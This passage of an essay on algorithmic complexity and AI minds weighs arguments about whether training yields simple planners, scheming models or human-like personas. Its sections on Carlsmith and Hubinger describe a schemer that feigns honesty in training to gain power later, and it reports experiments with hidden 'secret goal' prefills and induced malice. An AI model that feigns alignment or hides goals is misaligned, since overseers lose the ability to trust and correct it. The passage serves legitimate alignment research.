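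Lempel-Ziv complexity can also differ greatly from $K$ for larger objects. The digits of π have a short program, but a compressor that looks for repetition cannot shorten them. An exhaustive planner's choices could look just as irregular, so its policy might count as extremely complex under this kind of bias, even though its program is short. A network that does a fixed amount of computation before each output could not run the planner's search anyway.

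Mingard and colleagues also say that other biases, which come from the training method, probably account for much of the recent progress in large systems such as GPT-4.

Fink (2026) suggests in *Why AI works* that combining rules in layers produces a simplicity bias. In his smallest example, two logical rules each read the same two bits, and a third rule combines their answers. With 16 possible rules in each position, there are 4,096 combinations. Of these, 680 always answer "true", while 168 compute "exactly one of the two bits is 1". Another 168 copy the first bit, which most people would call a simpler rule than "exactly one". Fink's measure of simplicity doesn't distinguish between these two rules, because it depends only on how unevenly the answers split between true and false.

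As the number of layers grows, random networks become more likely to compute constant functions. With six input bits and 243 layers, a random network has a 48% chance of answering "true" to every input and the same chance of always answering "false". By itself, this bias favours a system that ignores its surroundings over both a coin collector and a human-like agent. Training data have to rule out such systems, which leaves the question of which agent is easiest to find among those that do well in training.

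### Whether a simple goal saves anything

Carlsmith reconstructs an argument that training favours agents with simple goals, drawing largely on work by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. An algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other tasks, which should improve the network's performance. Suppose one model is honest in training because it values honesty. Another wants only to maximise the amount of hydrogen in the distant future, but it knows it is in training and acts honestly so that it can gain power later. Carlsmith calls the second kind of model a schemer. Both perform well, but if wanting hydrogen takes fewer parameters than valuing honesty, the schemer has more left to improve its performance. A great many long-term goals would motivate the same pretence, so training can select the simplest.

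Carlsmith estimates how much this could save in a model with a trillion parameters. If at most 1% of them represent concepts as complex as honesty, and the model has at least 10,000 such concepts, then each takes up at most

$$\frac{0.01 \times 10^{12}}{10{,}000} = 10^{6} \text{ parameters}$$

on average. A goal that took a single parameter would therefore save about one millionth of the model's capacity.

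Even that overstates the argument's strength, because a schemer has to understand honesty to fake it. An honest model and a schemer therefore both need only a pointer to a concept they already have. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn about, but someone who understands both doesn't obviously need a more complicated mind to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure.

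Some goals could still be simpler to specify than others if the model stored its concepts in a numbered list with the simpler ones first. If pleasure is number 15 and wabi-sabi is number 125,355, pointing to wabi-sabi takes about 13 more bits. Carlsmith gives a rough upper limit on such differences. Pointing to any entry in a list of $2^{50}$ concepts takes at most 50 bits, so at one parameter per bit, the simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

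Whether 50 bits is negligible depends on how the simplicity bias works. Freeing 50 parameters out of a trillion can hardly improve performance. But if training selected whole agents as a universal prior does, it would favour an agent that is 50 bits simpler by about $10^{15}$ to 1. Mingard and colleagues found a bias close to this for lists of 128 answers. It would be a large extrapolation to assume that training a trillion-parameter model is equally sensitive to differences between two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training.

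If training were that sensitive, other differences in length would matter too. A schemer has to work out when to pretend and when to stop, and this may take more than 50 parameters. Carlsmith has since written that he thinks this extra reasoning matters more than the simpler goal. The advantage of the schemer's simpler goal also shrinks if developers train the model to do something simple, such as collecting gold coins, because the model can then have exactly that goal.

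Another test of the argument is which goals it predicts. If training selects very strongly for simplicity and the route it takes doesn't matter, a model trained to collect coins could end up wanting hydrogen because hydrogen happened to be the easiest thing to want. Carlsmith is sceptical. He finds it more natural that such a model would want gold things in general, and points out that human goals are intelligibly connected to reproductive success. Overall, he thinks schemers probably can have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be quite small once a model understands the world well.

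### Networks without a separate goal

Carlsmith assumes in his estimate that models differ only in their goals, as he says Hubinger does in his analysis. Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this assumption in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They argue that a network that keeps its goal separate from its planner must store information that might be useful for some other goal, and can't use shortcuts that work only for its current goal. In practice, training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from separate reusable parts. If a network has no separate goal, it can't be made simpler by shortening the description of its goal.

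Belrose and Pope go further and say that an AI has no true underlying goal. It has habits that different situations trigger, and people may or may not find it useful to summarise these as a goal. Even an explicit score inside a system need not determine what the system as a whole pursues. In their example, a hospital uses a language model to propose plans for an operation, and a second program chooses the one that seems least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the language model proposes vastly more plans, the hospital is more likely to end up with a strange plan that happens to score well, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever and never operating, than to start blackmailing patients. Belrose and Pope admit that a network that learned to search on its own would probably not be built like this, but they expect it to behave similarly.

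Carlsmith replied in a comment on their essay that explicit goals clearly explain some behaviour. For example, a person buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York and know the ticket will get them there. He agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a looser sense. But his argument is about models that plan as strategically as people do, and he treats whether training produces such models as a separate question.

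Belrose and Pope don't expect training to produce a planner with a separately stated goal, so the objection counts against the simple agent as well as the schemer. An agent made of many habits that depend on the situation is organised more like a human, although the habits themselves might be nothing like a human's.

Hubinger defended the picture with a separate goal in the same discussion, while granting that it isn't very realistic. He pointed out that schemers could be more probable as a group even if no single schemer were simpler than an honest model. Suppose the honest goal takes 20 bits and each schemer's goal takes 25, of which 15 make it a long-term goal and 10 specify which one. The honest goal is then 32 times as probable as any one schemer's goal. But if all 1,024 settings of the last 10 bits lead to scheming, the schemers together are 32 times as probable as the honest model.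 One of the essay's authors replied that there is no reason to expect this reasoning about idealised computers to apply to neural networks.

Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. A network could memorise its training examples and give the same answer to everything else. That sounds simpler than answering every new question correctly, yet trained networks usually generalise. Carlsmith replied that fitting the examples and then switching to a completely different rule doesn't seem simple to him. The seven-bit experiment supports him, because a list that follows one pattern throughout is easier to compress than one that records 64 separate answers.

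A more promising objection draws on known biases of neural networks. Belrose and Pope say that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it can get away with misbehaving. Carlsmith would like to see this objection developed, since direct evidence about training would outweigh any argument from ignorance.

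### A network that already models people

The argument for human-like agents starts from a network that has already learned to predict human text. Developers give a chatbot's network this training first (pre-training), then adjust it to respond well in conversations between a user and an assistant (post-training). Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training teaches the network to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training mainly selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and they say others have proposed versions of the idea since 2022.

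Predicting a story about two colleagues who want the same job requires some model of what each of them believes and wants. A network trained on millions of such stories can therefore represent agents with many different goals and circumstances. Marks and colleagues argue that reusing one of these characters is a simple way to fit the post-training data. The data consist almost entirely of conversations, and developers reward responses that a helpful and knowledgeable person could give. Marks and colleagues also expect deep learning to adapt existing machinery where it can, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. They therefore expect a network that can already simulate agents to reuse that ability rather than learn a new kind of agent from scratch.

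A related reason is that post-training may teach a network little that is new, though the evidence is mixed. One study found that language models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while another found that small models seemed to acquire new abilities when trained on difficult chess puzzles.

### Evidence for the Assistant as a character

Some of the best evidence comes from cases where training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. When researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code, it also began to express a desire to harm people. A model trained to use archaic names for birds said that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. These results make much more sense if training changes the character the network simulates than if it only adds a habit, since somebody who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious,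 and somebody who uses the old names is more likely to be from the past.

Training on insecure code no longer makes the model broadly malicious if the user explicitly asks for that code. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, not to bully. Because the code is the same with or without the request, an explanation based on the model's character fits this result better than one based only on what the model has learned to write.

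Chatbots also describe themselves as human in ways their developers had no reason to encourage. When asked why humans crave sugar, a Claude model wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another, running a vending machine business, told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. This is weaker evidence for a human-like mind, because a mimic might write the same things.

Measurements inside the networks partly address that worry. In a model that had become malicious after narrow training, researchers found an internal pattern of activity that they could adjust to strengthen or weaken the malice. The same pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Other researchers found a direction in the network's activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction already exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful,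 professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

Marks and colleagues also discuss behaviour unlike any person's. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and one model contradicted itself repeatedly about whether 3 + 5 is 8. They attribute these errors to the network's limited abilities, just as an author who has a fact wrong may make a character get it wrong. This explanation may well be right, but it makes the theory harder to test. If human-like behaviour supports the theory and strange behaviour is a failed attempt at human-like behaviour, observers need an independent way to tell what the network was simulating.

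### Rival accounts of what pursues the goals

Even if the Assistant is a human-like character, something else in the system might have goals of its own. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities and are unsure which is closest to the truth:

| View | What pursues goals | Does knowing the Assistant's character suffice to predict the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters, which the network runs as a neutral simulation | Yes |
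| Faithful actor | Another character, who always stays in the Assistant's role | Yes |
| Unfaithful actor | Another character, who may distort the role for its own ends | No |
| Narrative | A story in which the Assistant might, for example, become corrupt | No |
| Router | The characters, and a simple mechanism that chooses between them | Not entirely |
| Shoggoth (named after a fictional monster) | The network itself, which plays the Assistant for alien reasons | No |

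A router, a mechanism that selects which character a system plays, would combine the simple and human-like kinds of agent. If developers trained a system to keep users talking, it might learn to switch to whichever character a given user found most engaging. Each character could be thoroughly human-like and have no wish to prolong the conversation, while the router served the one simple goal of prolonging it.

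One experiment suggests that post-training changes more than what the model writes as the Assistant. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to toss a coin. If it landed heads, the model would work out a dice probability. If it landed tails, the model would write a program for poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message, not reply to it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, and across 50 versions of the test it generally favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. Before post-training, the model usually gave each outcome a probability of about one half.

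We would not expect a network that only predicted what users write to favour heads. The result could mean either that the network itself has acquired preferences or that the Assistant's traits have carried over to the network's other characters. However, when the researchers gave a later model a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, the model treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. This counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view, since the model showed no sign of pursuing anything outside the conversation.

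Marks and colleagues expect the case for personas to weaken if post-training grows enough to give networks more opportunity to learn new kinds of agency. It could also weaken if developers train systems on tasks that no human-like character fits, such as interpreting industrial sensors or running equipment in hundreds of factories. Networks that started with random parameters have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour without a persona. However, post-training expanded a great deal during 2025, and their impression was that the persona model had not become a worse guide to how AI assistants behave. Text about earlier chatbots also keeps entering the training data, which gives later networks a more detailed AI character to reuse.

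### Two starting points

The case for simple agents and the case for personas measure complexity from different starting points. For a blank network, the whole agent has to come from training. For a network $M$ that already models people, a better guide is $K(\text{agent}\,|\,M)$, the length of a description that can refer to anything in $M$. (It is only a guide, because training may not find the shortest description, and the experiments on seven-bit functions measured the bias of networks with random parameters.)

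In the earlier illustration, a planner with one goal takes 10,000 bits from scratch and a human-like agent takes a million. If $M$ can simulate a billion characters, about 30 bits are enough to pick one. The order is then reversed, unless $M$ also contains a planner that training can reuse:

| What the network contains at the start | Planner with one goal | Human-like agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 10,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
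| Models of people | up to about 10,000 bits | about 30 bits |
| Models of people and of single-goal planners | about 30 bits | about 30 bits |

The bottom row is a real possibility, because training documents include stories about machines with a single goal. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, and think it came from fiction about AI. But a character who talks about paperclips may plan only as well as the people and machines in the stories, and may hide its secret much as a person would.

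Like the persona argument, Carlsmith's estimate starts from a network that understands the world, so the two are closer than they first appear. The persona argument extends his point about pointers to goals to cover pointers to whole agents, because a character has habits, emotions and ways of reasoning as well as goals.

When developers try to remove a faculty from a human-like character, the shortest edit may leave the faculty in place, as with the toy agent that needed an exception for its own pain. For example, Marks and colleagues suggest that training a chatbot to deny having emotions could lead the network to simulate a character who has emotions and hides them.

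The head start from pre-training has a limit. Suppose a character needs another 500 bits of adjustment to become a good chatbot, for a total of 530 bits. It is still far simpler to reach than a new planner that takes 10,000 bits. But if adjusting the character to run factories from raw sensor readings took 20,000 bits, and a planner designed for that task took only 12,000, the planner would be simpler to reach, even for a network that had learned a great deal about people.

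The head start does not make human-like minds simple in general. A description from scratch that relies on the network $M$ has to include $M$ itself, and $K(M)$ may be enormous because $M$ has absorbed a large amount of information from human writing. Developers who already have $M$ can leave out its length, but someone who wants to know what minds exist on a distant planet has to include it. A network trained on the writings of a very different species could presumably simulate that species' characters just as easily, but it might need a million bits of description to simulate a human.

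## What complexity cannot settle about agent architectures

A network that has learned from human writing can shorten the description of a human-like agent from a million bits to about 30. Changing the reference machine can have the same effect without any learning, and we can choose a machine that favours any agent.

### A machine with a one-bit human

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller starts with an ordinary universal machine and a string of a million random bits. He defines a second machine that prints this string when its input is 0. If the input starts with 1, the second machine ignores the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would, so it can still run every program, with one extra bit at the start. The random string has a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ on the ordinary machine and more than one half on the second.

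Now let the string be the code of the human-like agent, and use the same illustrative lengths as before:

| | Ordinary machine | Machine with a one-bit human |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with one goal | 10,000 bits | 10,001 bits |
| Human-like agent | 1,000,000 bits | 1 bit |
| Odds under a universal prior | $2^{990{,}000}$ to 1 for the planner | $2^{10{,}000}$ to 1 for the human-like agent |

This is consistent with the invariance theorem, because the translator that lets the ordinary machine simulate the new one has to contain the human-like agent and is about a million bits long. The ranking of two agents is certain to stay the same under a change of machine only if the difference in their complexity is larger than the combined length of the two translators, one for each direction.

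For any two agents, either can be the simpler one, depending on the choice of universal machine. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), algorithmic information theorists usually prove only what holds for every universal machine and treat numerical probabilities as correct up to a constant factor. By that standard, the theory doesn't rank two particular agents by simplicity.

This is a serious problem for arguments about how probable a mind is before any evidence. It matters much less for arguments about training, where experimenters can measure the bias directly.

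### AIXI on an unsuitable machine

AIXI's one-line definition contains the machine $U$, so AIXI depends on which machine is chosen. For pure prediction, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent that acts can do far worse, because it may never try the action that would correct its mistake.

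Leike and Hutter take any computable policy $\pi$ and imagine an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows $\pi$, but permanently stops giving reward once the agent does anything else. They then choose a machine that gives this environment a very high prior probability, and call the result a dogmatic prior. AIXI follows $\pi$ on this machine as long as it expects more than some small reward $\varepsilon$ from doing so. Since it never deviates, it never learns whether deviating would really end its rewards. If $\pi$ predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will get a third of the bits right, although it could get half of them right by tossing a coin.

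Another machine makes AIXI indifferent to what it does. Suppose the agent lives for $m$ cycles and has two possible actions. The machine reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a key, with one bit for each cycle, and swaps the agent's action for the other one when that cycle's bit is 1. All keys have the same weight, so the agent expects the same outcomes whatever it does, and every policy is optimal.

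Measured intelligence depends on the machine too, because Legg and Hutter's score averages an agent's reward over environments weighted by $2^{-K}$, and $K$ depends on the machine. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. An ordinary AIXI can also score close to zero if nearly all the weight falls on an environment that punishes the agent forever for taking AIXI's first action and rewards it forever for taking any other. Leike and Hutter prove that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine.

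If $\pi$ is the policy of a human-like agent, an AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior will act like that agent unless its expected future reward becomes very low. AIXI's equation is still short, but the machine $U$ now contains the human-like agent's description. AIXI is therefore evidence for a short planner only if $U$ is also short by some independent standard.

Extra exploration can make AIXI behave better. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. Leike and Hutter describe another exploring agent, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the optimum whichever machine is used to measure description length, but it has to take actions to which it assigns a very high probability of being extremely harmful or dangerous. Exploration also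 doesn't make description lengths agree between machines.

### The search for a natural machine

The one-bit machine is obviously contrived, and Müller tried to say exactly why. Perhaps unnatural machines are the ones that are hard for other machines to imitate. The ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to imitate the one-bit machine, which needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary machine.

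Müller turns this idea into a random walk. The walk starts at a universal machine, which receives one random bit. The machine then processes all further input as some other machine would, so the walk moves to that machine. If one of the two bits would lead to a machine that isn't universal, the walk uses the other bit. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, these shares could serve as natural weights for averaging over all machines. The average would give every string a probability that didn't depend on the choice of machine.

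Unfortunately, the walk has no such fixed shares. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal machines in which machine number $i$ leads to the next unless $i$ random bits in a row are all zero. The chance of staying on the chain for ever is

$$\left(1-\tfrac12\right)\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac18\right)\cdots \approx 0.29$$

The walk can therefore leave its starting point and never return, and the probability of finding it at any particular machine falls to zero. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus, because each machine mostly leads to a slightly modified copy of itself.

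Some smaller sets of machines have stable shares, but Müller proves that no such set is uniquely natural. We can modify every machine in a set that works so that it prints the coin collector's code whenever it would have printed the human-like agent's, and vice versa. The modified set works equally well but reverses the ranking of the two agents. If the original set already contained all the modified machines, the two agents have equal probability.

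Müller describes such swaps as renaming what the strings stand for, and concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. That is an argument rather than a theorem, and we could still choose a machine for reasons outside the mathematics, such as what is easy to build in our universe. We would then need to explain why ease of building should determine the probability of minds.

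Leike and Hutter consider calling a machine natural if short translators connect it to a reference machine in both directions. This test would exclude the indifferent machine, which needs $m$ extra bits to run an ordinary program, and a machine that is dogmatic about a complicated policy. But their bounds imply that a machine that is dogmatic about doing nothing could pass, because both its translators are short. They themselves object that the test only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

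### Whether ordinary languages agree closely enough

A practical reply is that nobody uses these strange machines, and that ordinary programming languages give similar enough answers. To test this, suppose that translating between two ordinary languages takes 50,000 bits in each direction, or about 6,000 characters of code. A gap of more than 100,000 bits is then certain to survive a change of language:

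| Comparison | Gap in bits | Certain to survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Toy agent with one rule for all bodies, with and without pain | 20 | No |
| Person described through physics, against a 10,000-bit planner | 9,070 | No |
| 10,000-bit planner against a million-bit human-like agent | 990,000 | Yes |
| Genome against a list of every connection in a brain | about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ | Yes |

The reply works for the main comparison between the planner and the human-like agent if the two lengths are right. It doesn't work for arguments that depend on a difference of a few bits.

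Agreement between ordinary languages may also reflect their common origin, since people designed them all for similar tasks. And it isn't clear what counts as part of a language, since many come with libraries of ready-made code. If a library contained a network trained on human writing, a few lines of code could produce a human-like character. Similarly, the one-bit machine is an ordinary machine with a description of a human built in. In general, a machine with some information $y$ built in gives $x$ a length of roughly $K(x|y)$, so choosing a machine is much like choosing what background knowledge to allow.

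Defenders of universal priors also reply that different priors converge as more data come in. They answer the objection that no program can compute these priors by pointing to computable approximations. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that the two replies conflict, because the computable approximations do not always converge. Convergence would help little with unobserved minds anyway, since there are no data about them.

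### Comparing two upper bounds

Even on an agreed machine, there is no general way to calculate how complex two agents are. A researcher could run every program shorter than the shortest one known to print an agent, and lower the upper bound on that agent's complexity whenever one of them printed it. But some programs would still be running, and no general method can tell which of them will ever stop.

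The shortest known program for an agent gives only an upper bound on its complexity, so comparing two such programs doesn't show which agent is simpler. If the shortest known programs for the planner and the human-like agent are 10,000 bits and a million bits long, the planner's true complexity could still be 9,000 bits and the human-like agent's 8,000. The genome has already given us a far shorter description of a human-like mind than an earlier one, and someone may find one that is shorter still.

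Gregory Chaitin showed that any given set of axioms can prove only limited lower bounds on complexity. Suppose a program searches through everything that follows from the axioms until it finds a proof that a particular string has a complexity of more than a million bits, and then prints that string. If the program is 20,000 bits long, including the axioms, it has printed the string using far fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the proof. As long as the axioms prove nothing false, no such proof can exist. Those axioms therefore can't establish a lower bound much above 20,000 bits for any agent.

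Statistical evidence is more useful. The accidents that shaped one person's genome, like the million coin flips, give us reason to think the genome has no very short description. But much of this accidental detail is unrelated to what human-like minds share. The third step in the case for simple agents, that a human-like agent needs a long description, is plausible but unproven.

### Complex policies and complex minds

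The complexity of a policy can't be a reason to favour one architecture over another with the same policy, but we might still learn from it what kinds of agent do well. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, examined this with about 2,000 very small agents. Each was placed on a ring of 21 cells containing 0s and 1s, which changed at every step according to a fixed rule. The agent saw three bits, could stay or move to a neighbouring cell, and could leave its own cell alone, flip it or set it to 0 or 1. Its reward increased with the number of 1s nearby.

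He wrote the policies in a language with only six instructions. A computer generated 1,900 random programs of up to 20 instructions and ran each for 300 steps, alongside 100 agents that acted at random. To estimate a policy's complexity on a scale from 0 to 20, he simplified its program and then compressed it. He repeated the experiment with four rules for the ring:

| Rule | Correlation between complexity and reward | Average reward | Best reward found | Lowest complexity with that reward |
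|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 6 |
| 110 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 3 |
| 122 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 6 |
| 164 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 11 |

More complex policies earned hardly any more on average. The best reward found up to a given complexity correlated with complexity at between 0.70 and 0.94, but some positive correlation is inevitable because a running maximum can never fall. The best policy found also depended on how many programs were tested. In a version where each policy started with the ring as the previous one had left it, testing 9,500 programs instead of 1,900 raised the complexity of the best policy under rule 110 from 7 to 15.

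Even in this tiny language, different programs often had the same policy. For example, an instruction to move back one place in memory cancels an instruction to move forward. After simplification, only 1,349 of the 1,900 programs were distinct. Hernández-Orallo notes that the simplifier could miss shorter versions, so some of his estimates may be too high.

He also explains why complicated behaviour need not come from a complicated policy. Suppose an environment shows an agent a stream of random bits and rewards it for copying them. The agent's actions are as hard to compress as the stream, but its policy is only "copy what you see". An observer who inferred a complicated mind from those actions would be mistaking the environment's complexity for the agent's.

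A simple world does not always make good policies easy to find. Rule 164 produces the simplest patterns of the four rules, but random sampling that favoured short programs took more attempts to find the best policy under rule 164 than under rules 184 and 122.

The experiment doesn't compare architectures, because all the programmed agents work by running through a list of instructions at every step. To rank a planner against a collection of drives, we would have to measure mechanisms as well as policies, and decide whether to count lines of code, parameters or separate parts. The policy doesn't determine which of these to count, just as it doesn't determine which of its possible reward functions is the real one.

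### One agent against a whole class

Another difficulty is deciding what to compare. Suppose all planners share 9,900 bits of description and each needs another 100 bits for its goal, while all human-like agents share 9,950 bits and each needs another 100 for its individual character. One coin collector then takes 10,000 bits, and one human-like agent takes 10,050. If all $2^{100}$ goals and all $2^{100}$ characters are possible, the odds are:

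| Comparison | More probable | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| One coin collector against one human-like agent | Coin collector | $2^{50}$ to 1 |
| One coin collector against all human-like agents | Human-like agents | $2^{50}$ to 1 |
| All planners against all human-like agents | Planners | $2^{50}$ to 1 |

Anyone who argues that a future mind will probably be human-like because there are many ways to be human-like also needs to count the ways to be a planner.

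The result also depends on how broadly one defines "human-like". Suppose 60 of the 9,950 shared bits specify features such as a need for sleep and a fear of snakes. If an agent counts as human-like whatever the values of those 60 bits, the class is $2^{60}$ times larger. Human-like agents then beat planners by about 1,000 to 1, although no individual agent is simpler. Differences this small between classes can't settle a dispute when people disagree about what "human-like" means.

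Counting all the programs that produce the same agent makes little difference. As Müller notes, the probability that a random program prints a particular string is $2^{-K}$ up to a constant factor, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string printed by very many programs must therefore also have a short one.

### Whether prediction justifies the razor

The remaining question is why we should expect short descriptions to be more probable. One possible answer is that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. The argument for this is based on Solomonoff's method of prediction, which uses a universal prior. The method seems to prefer simple hypotheses, and it converges on the correct probabilities for data from any computable process.

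*Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* rejects this argument after restating it in Bayesian terms. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, sets out the mathematics that shows the problem. Give every candidate process $\mu_i$ a positive weight $w(i)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and predict with the weighted average of all the candidates. Whenever an outcome occurs, a forecaster loses $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to that outcome. For every sequence of outcomes $x$, however long, the losses satisfy

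$$\text{loss of the average on } x \;\le\; \text{loss of } \mu_i \text{ on } x \;-\; \log_2 w(i)$$

because the average gives $x$ at least $w(i)$ times the probability that $\mu_i$ gives it.

The proof does not rely on simplicity. Suppose a forecaster gives a weight of one half to a very long hypothesis and only $2^{-10}$ to a short one. If the short one is true, the forecaster loses at most 10 bits more than someone who knew the truth from the start. If the long one is true, it loses at most one bit more. In both cases its predictions end up correct. The guarantee depends on including the true process among the candidates, whatever weight it has. Sterkenburg identifies this as an assumption of effectiveness, where others see an assumption of simplicity.

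*A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) further weakens the connection with program length by showing that the machine's input tape need not be filled by a fair coin. A biased coin, or any of many other computable random sources, gives the same family of priors when combined with suitable universal machines.

A defender could reply that some preference for short hypotheses is unavoidable. The weights add up to no more than 1, so at most 1,024 hypotheses can have a weight of $2^{-10}$ or more, and every hypothesis beyond some length must have a lower weight. The same holds for any other threshold, so any prior over infinitely many hypotheses must eventually penalise length.

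The reply is correct, but the unavoidable preference for simplicity may begin only at very great lengths. A prior can favour a million-bit human over a 10,000-bit planner and start to penalise length only beyond two million bits. The preference therefore doesn't tell us which of two particular minds is more probable.

A forecaster who starts with badly chosen weights can also correct them as data arrive. Someone guessing what minds exist on a distant planet has no data to correct with, so the guess is just the prior. Sterkenburg's argument therefore weakens claims about unobserved minds more than the use of universal priors for prediction.

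Knowing the process that produces an output might give a better reason to expect simplicity, though the connection can be loose. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) studies processes less powerful than a universal machine. Simpler outputs of these processes are often more probable, but it is not that rare for the more complex of two outputs to be more probable. In one test on a simple kind of machine, predictions based on complexity were right only 63% of the time when the researchers sampled outputs uniformly.

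### Comparisons that can survive

Some claims about the complexity of minds avoid most of these problems. One is that, in Python without libraries and given no information about human beings, the shortest program for a planner whose goal is to make its camera's first pixel white is at least 500,000 bits shorter than any program with the policy of a typical adult. This claim specifies the machine, the two objects being compared and the background information, and the claimed gap is too large for ordinary translators between programming languages to close. We may never be able to prove the claim, but a sufficiently short program for the adult's policy would refute it.

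If a network trained on human writing counts as background, the human-like agent could have the shorter program, even if the simple agent's program is shorter without that background. Neither comparison shows which kind of mind is more likely to exist. For that, we would need evidence that whatever produces minds favours short programs, given the same language and background used in the comparison.

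Claims based on counting hold in every language. For example, at most 1,024 different minds can have ten-bit descriptions in any one language. But we can't tell by counting which minds have the short descriptions.
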